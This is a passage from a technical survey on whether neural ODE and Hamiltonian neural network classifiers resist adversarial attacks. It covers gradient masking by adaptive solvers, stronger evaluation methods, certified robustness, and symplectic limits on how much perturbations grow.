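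A small trajectory error implies a small energy error, because the energy varies smoothly with the state, but a model can have a small energy error and still have a large trajectory error. One example is a model of the frictionless spring with $k=m=1$ that runs one per cent too fast, with $dq/dt=1.01\,p$ and $dp/dt=-1.01\,q$. The model follows the correct circle, so its energy error is always zero. After 50 oscillations, however, it is half a turn ahead, and the predicted mass is on the opposite side from the real one. Comparing amplification factors would not reveal the error either, because both flow maps are rotations, with a worst-case amplification of 1 and an exponent of 0. The excess sensitivity at that moment is 2, because any small change to the input shifts the model's output by the correct amount but in the opposite direction to the true shift.

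## Are neural ODEs without physical structure robust to attack?

To tell whether a conservation law makes a neural ODE harder to attack, one has to know how the same kind of model fares without it. In 2019 two research groups reported that plain neural ODEs resist adversarial examples better than ordinary networks. Stronger attacks have since removed most of that advantage. They also revealed that the numerical solver can make a fragile model look robust, a possibility that any later experiment has to rule out.

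### The claim of natural robustness

Yan and colleagues compared neural ODE classifiers with convolutional networks on MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImgNet10, a ten-category subset of ImageNet that they assembled. Both networks had the same layers before and after the middle block and about the same number of parameters, roughly 140,000 on MNIST and SVHN and 280,000 on ImgNet10. The convolutional network had a residual block in the middle, and the neural ODE used the same layers, with time as an extra input, as its vector field. The group trained every model three times and attacked only images that the model had classified correctly, so a model that resisted every attack would score 100 per cent.

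After training on clean images alone, the neural ODE kept 42.1 per cent accuracy on MNIST under FGSM with a budget of 0.3, against 24.0 per cent for the convolutional network. On SVHN, with a budget of 8/255 (eight brightness levels out of 255), the neural ODE kept 30.9 per cent and the convolutional network 5.4 per cent. The neural ODE was also more accurate under heavy random noise on MNIST, at 73.2 per cent against 56.4 per cent. The group then added noisy images to the training data and attacked the models with PGD. The table gives the accuracies in per cent. TisODE is a modified neural ODE from the same paper, discussed below.

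| Dataset and PGD budget | Convolutional network | Neural ODE | TisODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.2 | 32.9 | 64.7 | 67.4 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.0 | 13.0 | 13.2 |
| SVHN, 3/255 | 32.4 | 50.9 | 52.0 |
| SVHN, 5/255 | 14.0 | 27.2 | 28.2 |
| ImgNet10, 5/255 | 11.2 | 12.3 | 14.5 |

The neural ODE's lead is large on both digit datasets, but on ImgNet10 it is about one point, no more than the spread between training runs.

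The two networks had equal numbers of parameters, but the neural ODE did more computation because it ran its middle layers ten times, once per Euler step, while the convolutional network ran them once. In an appendix, Yan and colleagues corrected for this on MNIST by repeating the residual block 20 times with shared weights and giving the neural ODE 20 Euler steps. The convolutional network's accuracy under FGSM with a budget of 0.3 rose from 24.0 to 49.7 per cent, and the neural ODE's lead shrank from 18 points to less than 4. Under PGD with a budget of 0.2, both did badly, at 11.8 per cent for the neural ODE and 4.8 per cent for the convolutional network. Repeating a residual block with shared weights is Euler's method with a step of 1, so most of the original lead seems to have come from the repetition and little from the finer time steps.

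### Trajectories that never cross

Yan and colleagues attributed the robustness to the fact that two trajectories with different starting states never meet. If the state is a single number, a point that starts between two neighbours must also finish between them, because its trajectory can't cross theirs. The neighbours' final positions therefore limit how far a small change in the point's starting state can move its final position. The group argued that convolutional networks have no such bound.

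Even in one dimension, the fence posts can move apart. Take the equation

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x-x^3,$$

which pushes positive numbers toward 1 and negative numbers toward −1. Two states that start at 0.001 and −0.001 end up almost exactly at 1 and −1 by time 10. The gap has grown a thousandfold, and no trajectories have crossed.

In two dimensions, a pair of neighbours can't enclose a point. Let $dx_1/dt=10\,x_2$ and $dx_2/dt=0$. A point at the origin stays there, and its neighbours at $(0.1,0)$ and $(-0.1,0)$ don't move either. A perturbed point that starts at $(0,0.05)$, closer to the origin than either neighbour, moves past the neighbour at $(0.1,0)$ and reaches $(0.5,0.05)$ at time 1, so its distance from the origin grows tenfold. Enclosing a point in the plane takes a closed curve of neighbours, which the flow can stretch into a long, thin loop.

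The non-crossing theorem holds for both fragile and robust neural ODEs, so it can't explain why only some resist attack. The property also isn't specific to differential equations, since a residual layer whose correction has a Lipschitz constant below 1 also maps distinct inputs to distinct outputs.

TisODE, short for time-invariant steady neural ODE, adds a stronger restriction. Its vector field doesn't depend on time, and the training loss includes the penalty

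$$L_{\mathrm{ss}}=\sum_i\left\|\int_T^{2T}\big|f(\xi_i(t))\big|\,dt\right\|,$$

summed over the training examples, which rewards trajectories that come to rest after the final time $T$. The justification assumes that the perturbed starting state lies on the original trajectory, at the point that the original state reaches at some time $T'\le T$. Because the vector field is the same at all times, the perturbed state then follows the same path with a head start of $T'$ and finishes at $\xi(T+T')$. If the state hardly moves after $T$, the two outputs are close.

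An attacker has no reason to perturb the input along the trajectory, which is only one direction out of $n$. The equation $dx/dt=x-x^3$ meets both of TisODE's requirements almost perfectly by time 10, yet it can send nearby starting points to opposite equilibria. The reported gains over the plain neural ODE are accordingly small, at most 2.7 points under PGD in the table.

TisODE looks far better when the models are trained on FGSM examples. It then kept 78.9 per cent accuracy on MNIST under PGD with a budget of 0.3, against 12.3 for the plain neural ODE and 5.3 for the convolutional network. But the same model scored 66.5 per cent under FGSM with a budget of 0.5, at which no classifier can do better than guess against the strongest possible attack. FGSM evidently missed perturbations that exist for most of the images, which is a good reason to doubt the 78.9 per cent as well.

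### A stable design under stronger attacks

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, designed a neural ODE to be stable whatever its weights. Its state has two halves, $x$ and $z$, which drive each other:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\sigma(-W^\top z-\gamma x),\qquad \frac{dz}{dt}=\sigma(Wx-\gamma z).$$

Here $W$ holds the weights, $\sigma$ is the activation function and $\gamma$ is a small damping factor. Without $\sigma$ and $\gamma$, the equation is linear with a skew-symmetric matrix, and its flow map preserves distances. For the full equation, the paper's theorem guarantees that a sufficiently small change to the input causes only a small change in the output, however long the integration time.

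The proof has a gap because it infers stability from the Jacobian's eigenvalues having negative real parts at each state. Guglielmi and colleagues warn that this is not enough when the Jacobian changes along the trajectory. The theorem also requires the damping $\gamma$ to be positive, but the experiments normally set it to zero.

With $\gamma=0$, the network has a Hamiltonian structure that is not obvious from its design. Let $y=(x,z)$, let $A$ be the skew-symmetric matrix built from $W$, and let $u=Ay$. Then $du/dt=A\,\sigma(u)$, and $\sigma(u)$ is the gradient of a scalar function of $u$, so $u$ evolves in Hamiltonian form and conserves an energy. The network's performance under attack is therefore also relevant to models with explicit physical structure.

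Huang and colleagues trained two versions on clean CIFAR-10 images. SONet uses the stable block throughout, and SOBlock uses it only as the first layer of a residual network. For comparison, they trained an ordinary residual network with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. The attack budget was 0.031 (about 8/255) in the maximum norm. The accuracies below are in per cent.

| Attack | SONet | SOBlock | Residual network with TRADES |
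|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4 | 91.6 | 76.3 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 61.6 | 62.4 | 45.2 |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 24.3 | 55.4 | 44.7 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 11.2 | 0.0 | 39.8 |
| SPSA | 15.1 | 11.7 | 66.0 |

If the group had stopped testing after 20 steps of PGD, it could have reported a network that beat adversarial training by 16 points and kept its clean accuracy. The Carlini–Wagner attack also follows gradients, but it replaces the usual cross-entropy loss with the difference between the correct class's score and the highest wrong one. SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) needs no gradients from the model. It nudges the input in random directions and estimates the slope from how the scores change.

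SPSA was weaker than PGD against the TRADES network, as expected of an attack with less information. But SPSA was far stronger than PGD against SOBlock, even with only 20 iterations, which is a classic sign of gradient masking.

The group then changed the solver. With a larger residual network around the stable block and an adaptive solver, SOBlock kept 71.2 per cent accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. With Euler's method or RK4 at a fixed step size of 1, its accuracy fell to zero. The same change reduced a plain neural ODE's accuracy from 42.7 per cent to zero. Clean accuracy barely changed with the solver, so the apparent robustness depended on the adaptive steps.

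This finding can't explain the results of Yan and colleagues, who used fixed Euler steps, although it has often been taken to explain all the early results, including in *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs*. The lead that Yan and colleagues reported for neural ODEs is better explained by the unequal computation and by attacks too weak to show how fragile both kinds of network were.

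### How the gradients go wrong

An adaptive solver such as the Dormand–Prince method, which Huang and colleagues used by default, computes each step at two levels of accuracy and takes the difference as an estimate of the error. Let $e$ be that estimate divided by the tolerance. If $e\le1$, the solver accepts the step. Otherwise it discards the step and tries a shorter one. Within fixed limits, the next step size is roughly

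$$h_{\text{new}}=0.9\,h\,e^{-1/5}.$$

The input therefore affects the output in two ways, through the state and through the choice of steps. A tiny change to the input can make the solver reject a step it would otherwise accept, which causes a jump in the output that no gradient can describe. Between jumps, the step sizes vary smoothly with the input, but software that treats them as constants leaves their effect out of the gradient. The adjoint method of Chen and colleagues also takes separate steps in its backward solve, so it approximates the gradient of the exact differential equation rather than the gradient of the discrete steps that produced the output. A loose tolerance makes these discrepancies larger.

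Huang and colleagues recorded the solver's steps during an attack on a plain neural ODE. With a tolerance of 0.1, the solver covered the whole time interval in two steps, and the boundary between them moved from 0.262 to 0.244 over 1,000 PGD iterations. With a tolerance of 0.001, the end of the first step moved only from 0.097 to 0.094. An attacker can also target the steps directly. In *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs*, such an attack with a budget of 0.1 changed the step sequence for 98.9 per cent of MNIST images in a model with standard training.

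Gradients can fail even with a perfect solver if the flow saturates, meaning that almost every starting state ends near one of a few resting points. Under $dx/dt=x-x^3$, a state that starts at 0.1 is very close to 1 by time 10, and the derivative of its final position with respect to its starting position is about two millionths. Yet a shift of −0.11 would send it to −1, because it would cross the boundary at $x=0$, where the derivative is about 22,000. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so even a tiny gradient would be enough if it were exact, but rounding and solver errors can be larger than the gradient.

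The cross-entropy loss can saturate too. With two classes, if the correct score leads by 20, the slope of the loss with respect to that lead is about two billionths, whereas the Carlini–Wagner objective keeps a slope of 1 as long as the answer is correct. This probably explains part of what Huang and colleagues saw. Their abstract attributes the robustness mainly to the adaptive solver, but the Carlini–Wagner attack computed its gradients through the same solver and still reduced SOBlock's accuracy to zero, so the solver can't have destroyed all the useful gradient information.

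Gradient masking can occur even in a smooth model. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) lists non-differentiable components, randomness and vanishing gradients as the usual causes, but documents an extreme case in a fully differentiable network with skip connections.

### Loosening the solver as a defence

Carrara, Caldelli and colleagues made the other early claim in *On the Robustness to Adversarial Examples of Neural ODE Image Classifiers*. They compared a residual network, a mixed network with an ODE block after its first residual layers, and a network made almost entirely of one ODE block. All the ODE blocks used the adaptive Dormand–Prince solver. They attacked the networks using PGD with at most ten iterations. The networks differed greatly in size, with 600,000, 220,000 and 80,000 parameters on MNIST.

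With an accurate solver (tolerance 0.0001) and a maximum-norm budget of 0.1, the attack succeeded on 32 per cent of MNIST images for the residual network, 31 per cent for the mixed network and 12 per cent for the ODE-only network. Adding an ODE block to an ordinary network thus made almost no difference. On CIFAR-10, the attack fooled all three networks every time with a budget of just 0.03.

Loosening the tolerance from 0.0001 to 1 after training made attacks less successful. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.01, the success rate against the ODE-only network fell from 73 to 28 per cent, while its error on clean images rose only from 9.1 to 11.3 per cent. Carrara and colleagues suggested that a coarse solution blurs the decision boundary and so weakens the perturbation. Huang and colleagues found the same trend in models trained at each tolerance and interpreted it as gradient masking.

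A later study, *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of Neural ODE Image Classifiers* (Carrara, Caldelli and colleagues, 2022), used the Carlini–Wagner attack. On MNIST, the attack's success rate fell from 99.7 per cent at the most accurate solver setting to 69.7 per cent at the least accurate. On CIFAR-10, it stayed at 100 per cent at every setting, but the perturbations grew about sixfold. At the most accurate setting, the CIFAR-10 perturbations were slightly smaller than those that fooled the residual network, so the neural ODE had no natural advantage there.

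If the attack finds only larger perturbations when the solver tolerance is loose, the model may be harder to fool, or poor gradients may make the search less efficient. One way to tell is to find perturbations with an accurate solver and test them on the model with the loose tolerance. If small perturbations still fool it, the loose tolerance has only hidden them from the attack.

Carrara, Falchi and Amato (2021), in *Defending Neural ODE Image Classifiers from Adversarial Attacks with Tolerance Randomization*, used the effect to detect adversarial images by varying the tolerance at random. They report high detection rates against attackers who know the classifier but not the detector. Those rates don't measure security against an attacker who knows about the random tolerances and could average the gradient over many of them.

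### What a credible test needs

An evaluation should attack the computation that produces the answer, using the same solver, tolerance and steps, and should differentiate through those steps instead of relying only on the adjoint method. The evidence comes from diffusion purification, a defence that cleans an image by solving a differential equation with random noise before it is classified. *Test-time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost* (2024) compared an attack that treated the solver as a single call with one that read out the state at each of 100 steps. The second attack left the purified classifier with much lower accuracy, so the usual single-call attack had overstated its robustness.

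The attack also needs enough iterations and more than one loss. SONet dropped 37 points between 20 and 1,000 steps of PGD. SOBlock dropped only 7, but fell to zero when the attack used a different loss. AutoAttack, a standard suite, covers several of these needs by combining versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a search for the nearest class boundary and a gradient-free attack called Square.

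Even AutoAttack results need to be checked with gradient-free methods. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) re-tested SODEF, a neural ODE defence built on stable equilibria. Using more attack steps and restarts cut SODEF's accuracy by about 9 points but barely changed the accuracy of most other defences in the comparison. RayS, a black-box attack that uses only the predicted label, also lowered SODEF's accuracy more than the white-box attacks in AutoAttack did.

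Transferred attacks are another safeguard, but a software default can weaken them. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) examined a version of SODEF that places a neural ODE on top of an adversarially trained network. Its designers had reported 57.8 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, based partly on images that AutoAttack had made for the underlying network. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, so most of these images were clean. Croce and colleagues kept the perturbed images that raised the underlying network's loss the most, whether or not they had fooled it. SODEF's accuracy fell to 52.2 per cent, below the 53.9 per cent of the underlying network without the ODE layer.

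Finally, the test should cover a range of budgets, and accuracy should never increase as the budget grows. The results in *Ortho-ODE* fail this check, although they appear to confirm those of Yan and colleagues. Its residual network scores 28.2 per cent on MNIST under FGSM with a budget of 5/255, and 32.7 per cent under PGD with a budget of 0.2, which is about ten times larger. Every change allowed by the smaller budget is also allowed by the larger one, so either the PGD attack failed or the table has the wrong labels. *Ortho-ODE* also reports that neural ODEs do poorly against gradient-free attacks.

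Researchers still use single-step attacks. De Marinis and colleagues used FGSM and its Euclidean counterpart to compare their stabilised neural ODEs with other models on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images. The accuracies they measured depend on the choice of attack and may be too high, but this doesn't affect their bound on how much the equation amplifies a change.

### From measured to certified robustness

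A neural ODE is not robust simply because it is a differential equation. *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), which introduced SODEF, reports that AutoAttack reduced a plain neural ODE's accuracy from 87.9 to 1.3 per cent on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, using perturbations with a Euclidean norm of at most 0.5. Under the same attack, accuracy was 4.1 per cent for TisODE and zero for the network without an ODE. These baselines come from a paper proposing a competing defence, but that matters little for a successful attack, because anyone can check that the altered image fools the model.

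*Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs* found the same fragility on MNIST. A neural ODE with standard training had 98.8 per cent accuracy on clean images, 23.2 per cent under attack with a perturbation budget of 0.1, and 0.3 per cent with a budget of 0.2. Adversarial training raised accuracy under these attacks to 95.4 and 59.4 per cent, so neural ODEs, like other networks, can benefit greatly from it.

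The paper's method, GAINS, tries to prove robustness instead of testing it with attacks. An ordinary adaptive solver can choose from a continuous range of step sizes, which leaves infinitely many possible computations to check. GAINS only lets the solver keep its step size or multiply or divide it by a fixed factor. It then builds a graph of all the step sequences that inputs within the perturbation budget could trigger, merging those that reach the same time with the same step size. It computes upper and lower bounds on the state through this graph. If the correct class's score stays above the others for every value within the final bounds, no perturbation within the budget can change the answer, regardless of the model's gradients.

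GAINS could not certify any test images for models trained with ordinary or adversarial methods. When training minimised the worst-case loss under its bounds, GAINS certified 89.0 per cent of MNIST images at a budget of 0.1, but clean accuracy fell to 95.5 per cent. A model trained for larger perturbations had a certified accuracy of 79.7 per cent at a budget of 0.2. On FashionMNIST, the best certified accuracy at 0.1 was 62.5 per cent. The guarantee covers the solver as well as the equation, which matters because an attack could still change the solver's step sequence for at least 65 per cent of MNIST images in the certified models.

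## Does conserving energy stop a small perturbation from growing?

An ordinary neural ODE has little resistance to strong attacks, so if a Hamiltonian one resists better after the same training, the difference must come from its structure. Conserving energy doesn't stop a small change to a state from growing, even if it keeps the state itself from running away. Two states can each keep their energy exactly while the gap between them grows exponentially. Hamiltonian form even rules out a flow map that shrinks every small change, the property a designer of robust classifiers would most want.

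### What a level set limits

When the Hamiltonian does not depend on time, each trajectory stays on a level set, the set of all states with one particular energy. For the frictionless spring with $k=m=1$, the level sets are circles. If the level sets are bounded, so is the state, and the gap between two trajectories can't exceed the size of the region that holds them both. But an attacker starts with a tiny gap, which can grow by a large factor and still stay within this bound.

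For example, the function

$$H(q,p)=\frac{p^2}{2}-\frac{q^2}{2}+\frac{q^4}{4}$$

is the energy of a ball of unit mass in a landscape with two valleys and a ridge between them at $q=0$. All its level sets are bounded. Release one ball at rest at $q=0.001$ and another at $q=-0.001$. Their energies are equal and stay equal, but the balls roll into opposite valleys. By time 8.6 they are at about 1.41 and −1.41, so the gap has grown 1,400-fold.

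Conservation does limit the amplification, but from below. The final energy equals the initial energy for every starting state, so the derivatives of the two with respect to the starting state are also equal:

$$\nabla H(x(T))^\top Y(T)=\nabla H(x(0))^\top,\qquad\text{hence}\qquad \sigma_{\max}\ge\frac{\|\nabla H(x(0))\|}{\|\nabla H(x(T))\|}.$$

$Y(T)$ is the Jacobian of the flow map and $\sigma_{\max}$ is its largest singular value. The energy gradient has the same length everywhere on each of the spring's circles, so the amplification is at least 1. This holds for any vector field that conserves the energy, Hamiltonian or not, because two states with different energies cannot merge.

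### Why the singular values come in pairs

Hamiltonian form gives a stronger result that doesn't depend on the gradients. Let $S(t)$ be the matrix of second derivatives of $H$ along a trajectory, which is symmetric. The Jacobian of the vector field $J\nabla H$ is $JS$, so $dY/dt=JSY$. For positions and momenta, $J$ satisfies $J^\top J=I$ and $J^2=-I$. Therefore

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(Y^\top JY\big)=Y^\top S\,J^\top J\,Y+Y^\top J J\,S\,Y=Y^\top SY-Y^\top SY=0 .$$

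At time 0, $Y$ is the identity and $Y^\top JY=J$, so this equation holds at all later times. A matrix with this property is called symplectic. Rearranging the equation gives $YJY^\top=J$, so the transpose is also symplectic.

The rest of the proof follows McKinstrie and Kozlov (2025), in *Introduction to the symplectic group Sp(2)*. The squared singular values of $Y$ are the eigenvalues of $P=Y^\top Y$, and the two symplectic equations give $PJP=J$. Suppose that $e$ is an eigenvector with $Pe=s^2e$. Then

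$$Je=PJPe=s^2\,P(Je),\qquad\text{so}\qquad P(Je)=\frac1{s^2}\,Je .$$

If the flow stretches a direction $e$ by a factor $s$, it scales the perpendicular direction $Je$ by $1/s$. A state with $2n$ coordinates has $n$ such pairs of factors. In each pair, at least one factor is 1 or greater, so the worst-case amplification is never below 1. *Avoided crossings, degeneracies and Berry phases in the spectrum of quantum noise* (2025) uses the same pairing to analyse noise in quantum systems.

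The pairing also prevents small random perturbations from shrinking in root-mean-square size, because the squares of the two singular values in each pair average $(s^2+s^{-2})/2$, which is at least 1.

The same rule applies to lenses. McKinstrie and Kozlov point out that a light ray's distance from the optical axis and its slope correspond to position and momentum. An optical system can squeeze a beam into a narrower spot only by widening the range of its rays' angles.

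The proof does not use conservation of energy. $S$ can depend on time in any way, so the pairing also holds for classifiers whose Hamiltonian changes from layer to layer.

### Three systems that conserve energy exactly

The size of the amplification depends on the Hamiltonian. For a symplectic matrix with two rows and two columns, McKinstrie and Kozlov's formulas give

$$\sigma_{\max}=\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{F+2}+\sqrt{F-2}\right),$$

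where $F$ is the sum of the squares of the four entries. Three simple systems have the flow maps

$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos T&\sin T\\-\sin T&\cos T\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&T\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}\cosh T&\sinh T\\\sinh T&\cosh T\end{pmatrix}.$$

They belong to the unit-frequency oscillator (the spring with $k=m=1$), a free particle of unit mass, and a ball balanced on top of a hill, whose energy has a saddle point.

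| System | Energy | Level sets | Amplification at time 3 | Amplification at time 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator | $(q^2+p^2)/2$ | circles | 1 | 1 |
| Free particle | $p^2/2$ | straight lines | 3.3 | 10.1 |
| Saddle | $(p^2-q^2)/2$ | hyperbolas | 20.1 | about 22,000 |

The oscillator rotates all states together, so the distance between any two stays constant. Two free particles with slightly different momenta separate at a constant speed, so the gap between them grows roughly in proportion to time. At the saddle, the gap grows as $e^T$. For example, a ball at rest on the hilltop and one that starts at $q=p=0.01$ both have zero energy throughout, but by time 3 the distance between them is 20 times what it was at the start.

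### When the shape of the energy does limit growth

For some energies, conservation does keep gaps small. Let $H=\tfrac12x^\top Sx$, where $S$ is a constant matrix whose eigenvalues, the curvatures of the energy, lie between two positive numbers $c_1$ and $c_2$. The equation of motion is then linear, so the gap $v$ between two trajectories obeys the same equation as the state and has a conserved energy of its own. It follows that

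$$c_1\|v(T)\|^2\le v(T)^\top S\,v(T)=v(0)^\top S\,v(0)\le c_2\|v(0)\|^2,$$

and so the amplification is at most $\sqrt{c_2/c_1}$, however long the system runs. With $k=9$ and $m=1$, for example, the curvatures are 9 and 1 and the bound is 3. The system reaches it after a quarter of an oscillation, when a gap of 1 in position has become a gap of 3 in momentum.

The proof breaks down when the curvature varies from state to state, because the gap no longer has a conserved energy. Take

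$$H=\tfrac14\,(q^2+p^2)^2 .$$

Its trajectories are circles too, but a state at radius $r$ moves at angular speed $r^2$, so states further out rotate faster. Everywhere on the circle of radius 1, the energy has curvature 3 in the radial direction and 1 along the circle. The quadratic bound would be $\sqrt3\approx1.7$, but the true amplification is 6.2 at time 3 and 20 at time 10, and it keeps growing.

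Galimberti and colleagues use this effect to correct a claim about their own classifiers. In *A unified framework for Hamiltonian deep neural networks*, they had concluded from marginal stability that gradients can neither vanish nor explode during training. Their later paper gives a counterexample with constant weights, $dy/dt=\epsilon J\tanh(y)$. Its trajectories are closed loops, and a loop with more energy takes longer to complete. Two nearby points with different energies therefore move apart until they are on opposite sides of their loops, however close they start and however small $\epsilon$ is.

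A perturbation can also grow because a classifier's weights change from layer to layer. Suppose a spring of unit mass has stiffness 9 and then stiffness 1, for a quarter of an oscillation each. A position gap of 1 becomes a momentum gap of 3, which the softer spring turns into a position gap of 3. One round takes 2.1 units of time, and after five rounds the gap has grown 243-fold, although neither spring alone could amplify a gap by more than 3. A child pumping a swing uses the same mechanism. Penalising differences between neighbouring layers makes such jumps less likely, but even small, smooth changes in stiffness can drive this growth if they repeat at the right frequency.

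The logarithmic norm gives a bound that covers all these cases. The symmetric part of $JS$ is $(JS-SJ)/2$, which is zero if $S$ has the same curvature in every direction. If the curvatures along the trajectory always lie between $c_1$ and $c_2$, which may now be negative, then

$$\sigma_{\max}\le e^{(c_2-c_1)T/2}.$$

For the saddle, whose curvatures are 1 and −1, this gives exactly $e^T$. Keeping the curvatures close together would therefore limit the growth.

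A Hamiltonian flow that amplifies no small change at any state can only rotate and shift the data. Its singular values come in reciprocal pairs, so if none exceeds 1, they all equal 1 and the flow map preserves all distances. The output layer could absorb such a rotation and shift into its own weights, which would make the differential equation unnecessary. A Hamiltonian block that bends or stretches the data must amplify some change at some state, so the marginal stability described in *A unified framework* can't guarantee low sensitivity for a block that does something the output layer couldn't.

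### Small energy error, large state error

In a model of physical motion, amplification is not a fault if the real system has it too. But it also acts on the model's own errors. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, derive how differently energy and state respond. Let the true vector field be $J\nabla H$ and the learned one $J\nabla H+e$, where the error $e$ is nowhere longer than $\delta$. Along the model's trajectory $\hat x(t)$, the true energy changes at the rate

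$$\frac{d}{dt}H(\hat x)=\nabla H^\top\big(J\nabla H+e\big)=\nabla H^\top e,$$

because $J$ is skew-symmetric and the first term vanishes. Integrating over time gives

$$\big|H(\hat x(T))-H(\hat x(0))\big|\le T\,\delta\,\sup\|\nabla H\| .$$

In a bounded region the gradient of $H$ has a maximum length, so the energy error grows at most in proportion to time.

The state error is not protected in this way. After a short time $\tau$, the model is off by up to $\tau\delta$, and the true dynamics then amplify that error like any other, possibly as $e^{\lambda T}$. *Dynamical systems' based neural networks* proves an upper bound of $\delta T e^{LT}$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the vector field.

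At the saddle the two errors come apart completely. Let the learned energy be

$$\hat H=\frac{p^2-q^2}{2}+\delta\,\frac{p-q}{\sqrt2},\qquad \delta=0.001 .$$

The learned velocity is wrong by exactly 0.001 everywhere. A ball that starts at rest on the hilltop stays there under the true dynamics. Under the learned dynamics, it rolls off along the line $p=q$, where the true energy is zero, so by time 10 it is 22 units away with no energy error.

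The linear energy bound applies to any learned vector field, so it gives Hamiltonian models no advantage. Gruver and colleagues also argue that conserving the learned energy $\hat H$ doesn't help to conserve the true energy $H$, because small errors in the gradient can add up to a large difference between the two. In a bounded region, however, this difference is limited. Since $\hat H$ stays constant, the change in true energy equals the change in $H-\hat H$, which is at most $\delta D$ at all times if the trajectory stays in a convex region of diameter $D$ where the gradient error is below $\delta$. This bound doesn't grow with time, which is consistent with the levelling off that Kemunto and colleagues observed for a pendulum. The guarantee fails if the trajectory reaches states where the model is less accurate, and in the forecasting experiments of Gruver and colleagues the energy error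 grew with time for both kinds of model. Even if the energy error were zero, the state error could still grow.

### The same matrix trains the network and guides the attacker

For the designers of Hamiltonian classifiers, the lower limit on amplification was the goal. To train an early layer, backpropagation multiplies the gradient of the loss at the last layer by the transposed Jacobian of all the layers in between. If that Jacobian is close to zero, the early layers receive almost no signal and stop learning. Galimberti and colleagues prove that this can't happen when $J$ is constant and not zero. In the Euclidean norm, the symplectic equation gives

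$$\|J\|=\|Y^\top JY\|\le\|Y\|^2\,\|J\|,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \|Y\|\ge1,$$

for any depth and any weights. This short argument works for every constant skew-symmetric $J$, including those for which the singular values don't pair up exactly.

They tested the result on two interlocking crescents of points. In a 32-layer Hamiltonian network, the norms of these Jacobians stayed between 1 and 11 throughout training, and the network classified all the test points correctly. An ordinary network with 32 fully connected layers had norms near zero in most of its layers and did no better than chance. A norm of 11 means that, at some point in training, a small change to a hidden state could grow as much as elevenfold before the output layer.

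The phrase "non-vanishing gradients" slightly overstates the theorem, which concerns only the largest singular value. Because the singular values come in reciprocal pairs, a Jacobian with norm 11 also shrinks vectors in some direction to an eleventh of their length. If the gradient of the loss lies in that direction, it shrinks too.

Galimberti and colleagues also prove an upper bound, $\sqrt n\,e^{QT}$ with $Q=\sqrt n\,\max|\sigma'|\,\max\|K\|^2\,\|J\|$, and they recommend penalising large weights to keep this bound small. The penalty makes sense, but the bound is far looser than necessary. With 64 coordinates and all the other quantities set to 1, it allows growth by a factor of about 24,000. Grönwall's inequality gives a bound without either factor of $\sqrt n$, which allows growth by a factor of about 2.7 in the same case.

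Gradient-based attacks use the same matrix. In a contracting flow, the worst-case amplification falls below 1 after enough time, so every small change shrinks. The gradient with respect to the starting state then shrinks too, which weakens the training signal for the early layers. No symplectic map has a worst-case amplification below 1. Zakwan and colleagues achieve an amplification below 1 only by adding damping, which destroys the symplectic property.

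A Hamiltonian flow preserves volume in the state space, so it can't push almost all starting states toward a few resting points. This helps anyone testing such a classifier, because that kind of saturation can hide gradients from an attack. The solver or the loss function can still produce misleading gradients.

### What the solver adds or removes

The discussion so far applies to the exact solution of the differential equation, but the solver's discrete steps can increase or decrease the amplification. The oscillator is a useful example because its true amplification is always 1. The table shows the result of three steps of size 1, starting from $q=1$ and $p=0$. Backward Euler is a variant of Euler's method that uses the velocity at the end of the step instead of the start.

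| Method | Final energy relative to the initial energy | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | 1 | 1 |
| Forward Euler | 8 | 2.83 |
| Semi-implicit Euler | 1 | 1 |
| RK4 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Backward Euler | 0.125 | 0.35 |

Forward Euler doubles the energy at each step. Backward Euler halves it, so a frictionless system behaves as if it were heavily damped. A classifier that uses backward Euler could look robust because of the solver, even though its differential equation can't shrink every perturbation.

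Semi-implicit Euler is symplectic, meaning each step has a symplectic Jacobian, so the singular values still come in pairs. It doesn't conserve the energy exactly. For the oscillator it conserves the slightly different quantity $q^2+p^2-h\,qp$. With a step size of 1, the energy doubles after the second step and returns to its initial value after the third.

A symplectic method can still be unstable. With a step of 2.5, semi-implicit Euler multiplies some gaps by about 4 at every step and shrinks others to a quarter, which still satisfies the pairing. If the energy is ten times as strongly curved, the same instability appears at a step of 0.25.

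*Symplectic Neural Networks for learning Non-Separable Hamiltonians* (Choudhary, Kungurtsev and colleagues, 2026) cites a classical result that no method with a fixed step size can preserve both the energy and the symplectic structure unless it reproduces the exact solution. A designer therefore has to choose one. Galimberti and colleagues chose the symplectic structure, and their theorem on gradients also holds for networks with semi-implicit Euler layers.

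However, their own MNIST experiments used forward Euler with a step of 0.5. Zakwan and colleagues also used forward Euler, with a step of 0.1, when they found that undamped Hamiltonian networks did badly on noisy digits. For layers of this type with an activation function that never decreases, such as tanh, the energy has no negative curvature, so each forward Euler step preserves or increases volume. The worst-case amplification in these networks is therefore also at least 1.

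### What the output layer discards

The lower limit of 1 applies to the whole state, but an attacker controls only the input and a classifier uses only its scores. *Dynamical systems' based neural networks* describes a construction that exploits this difference. Take any vector field $f(z)$, add a second set of coordinates $p$ of the same size, and define $H(z,p)=p^\top f(z)$. Hamilton's equations become

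$$\frac{dz}{dt}=f(z),\qquad \frac{dp}{dt}=-\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial z}\right)^{\!\top}p .$$

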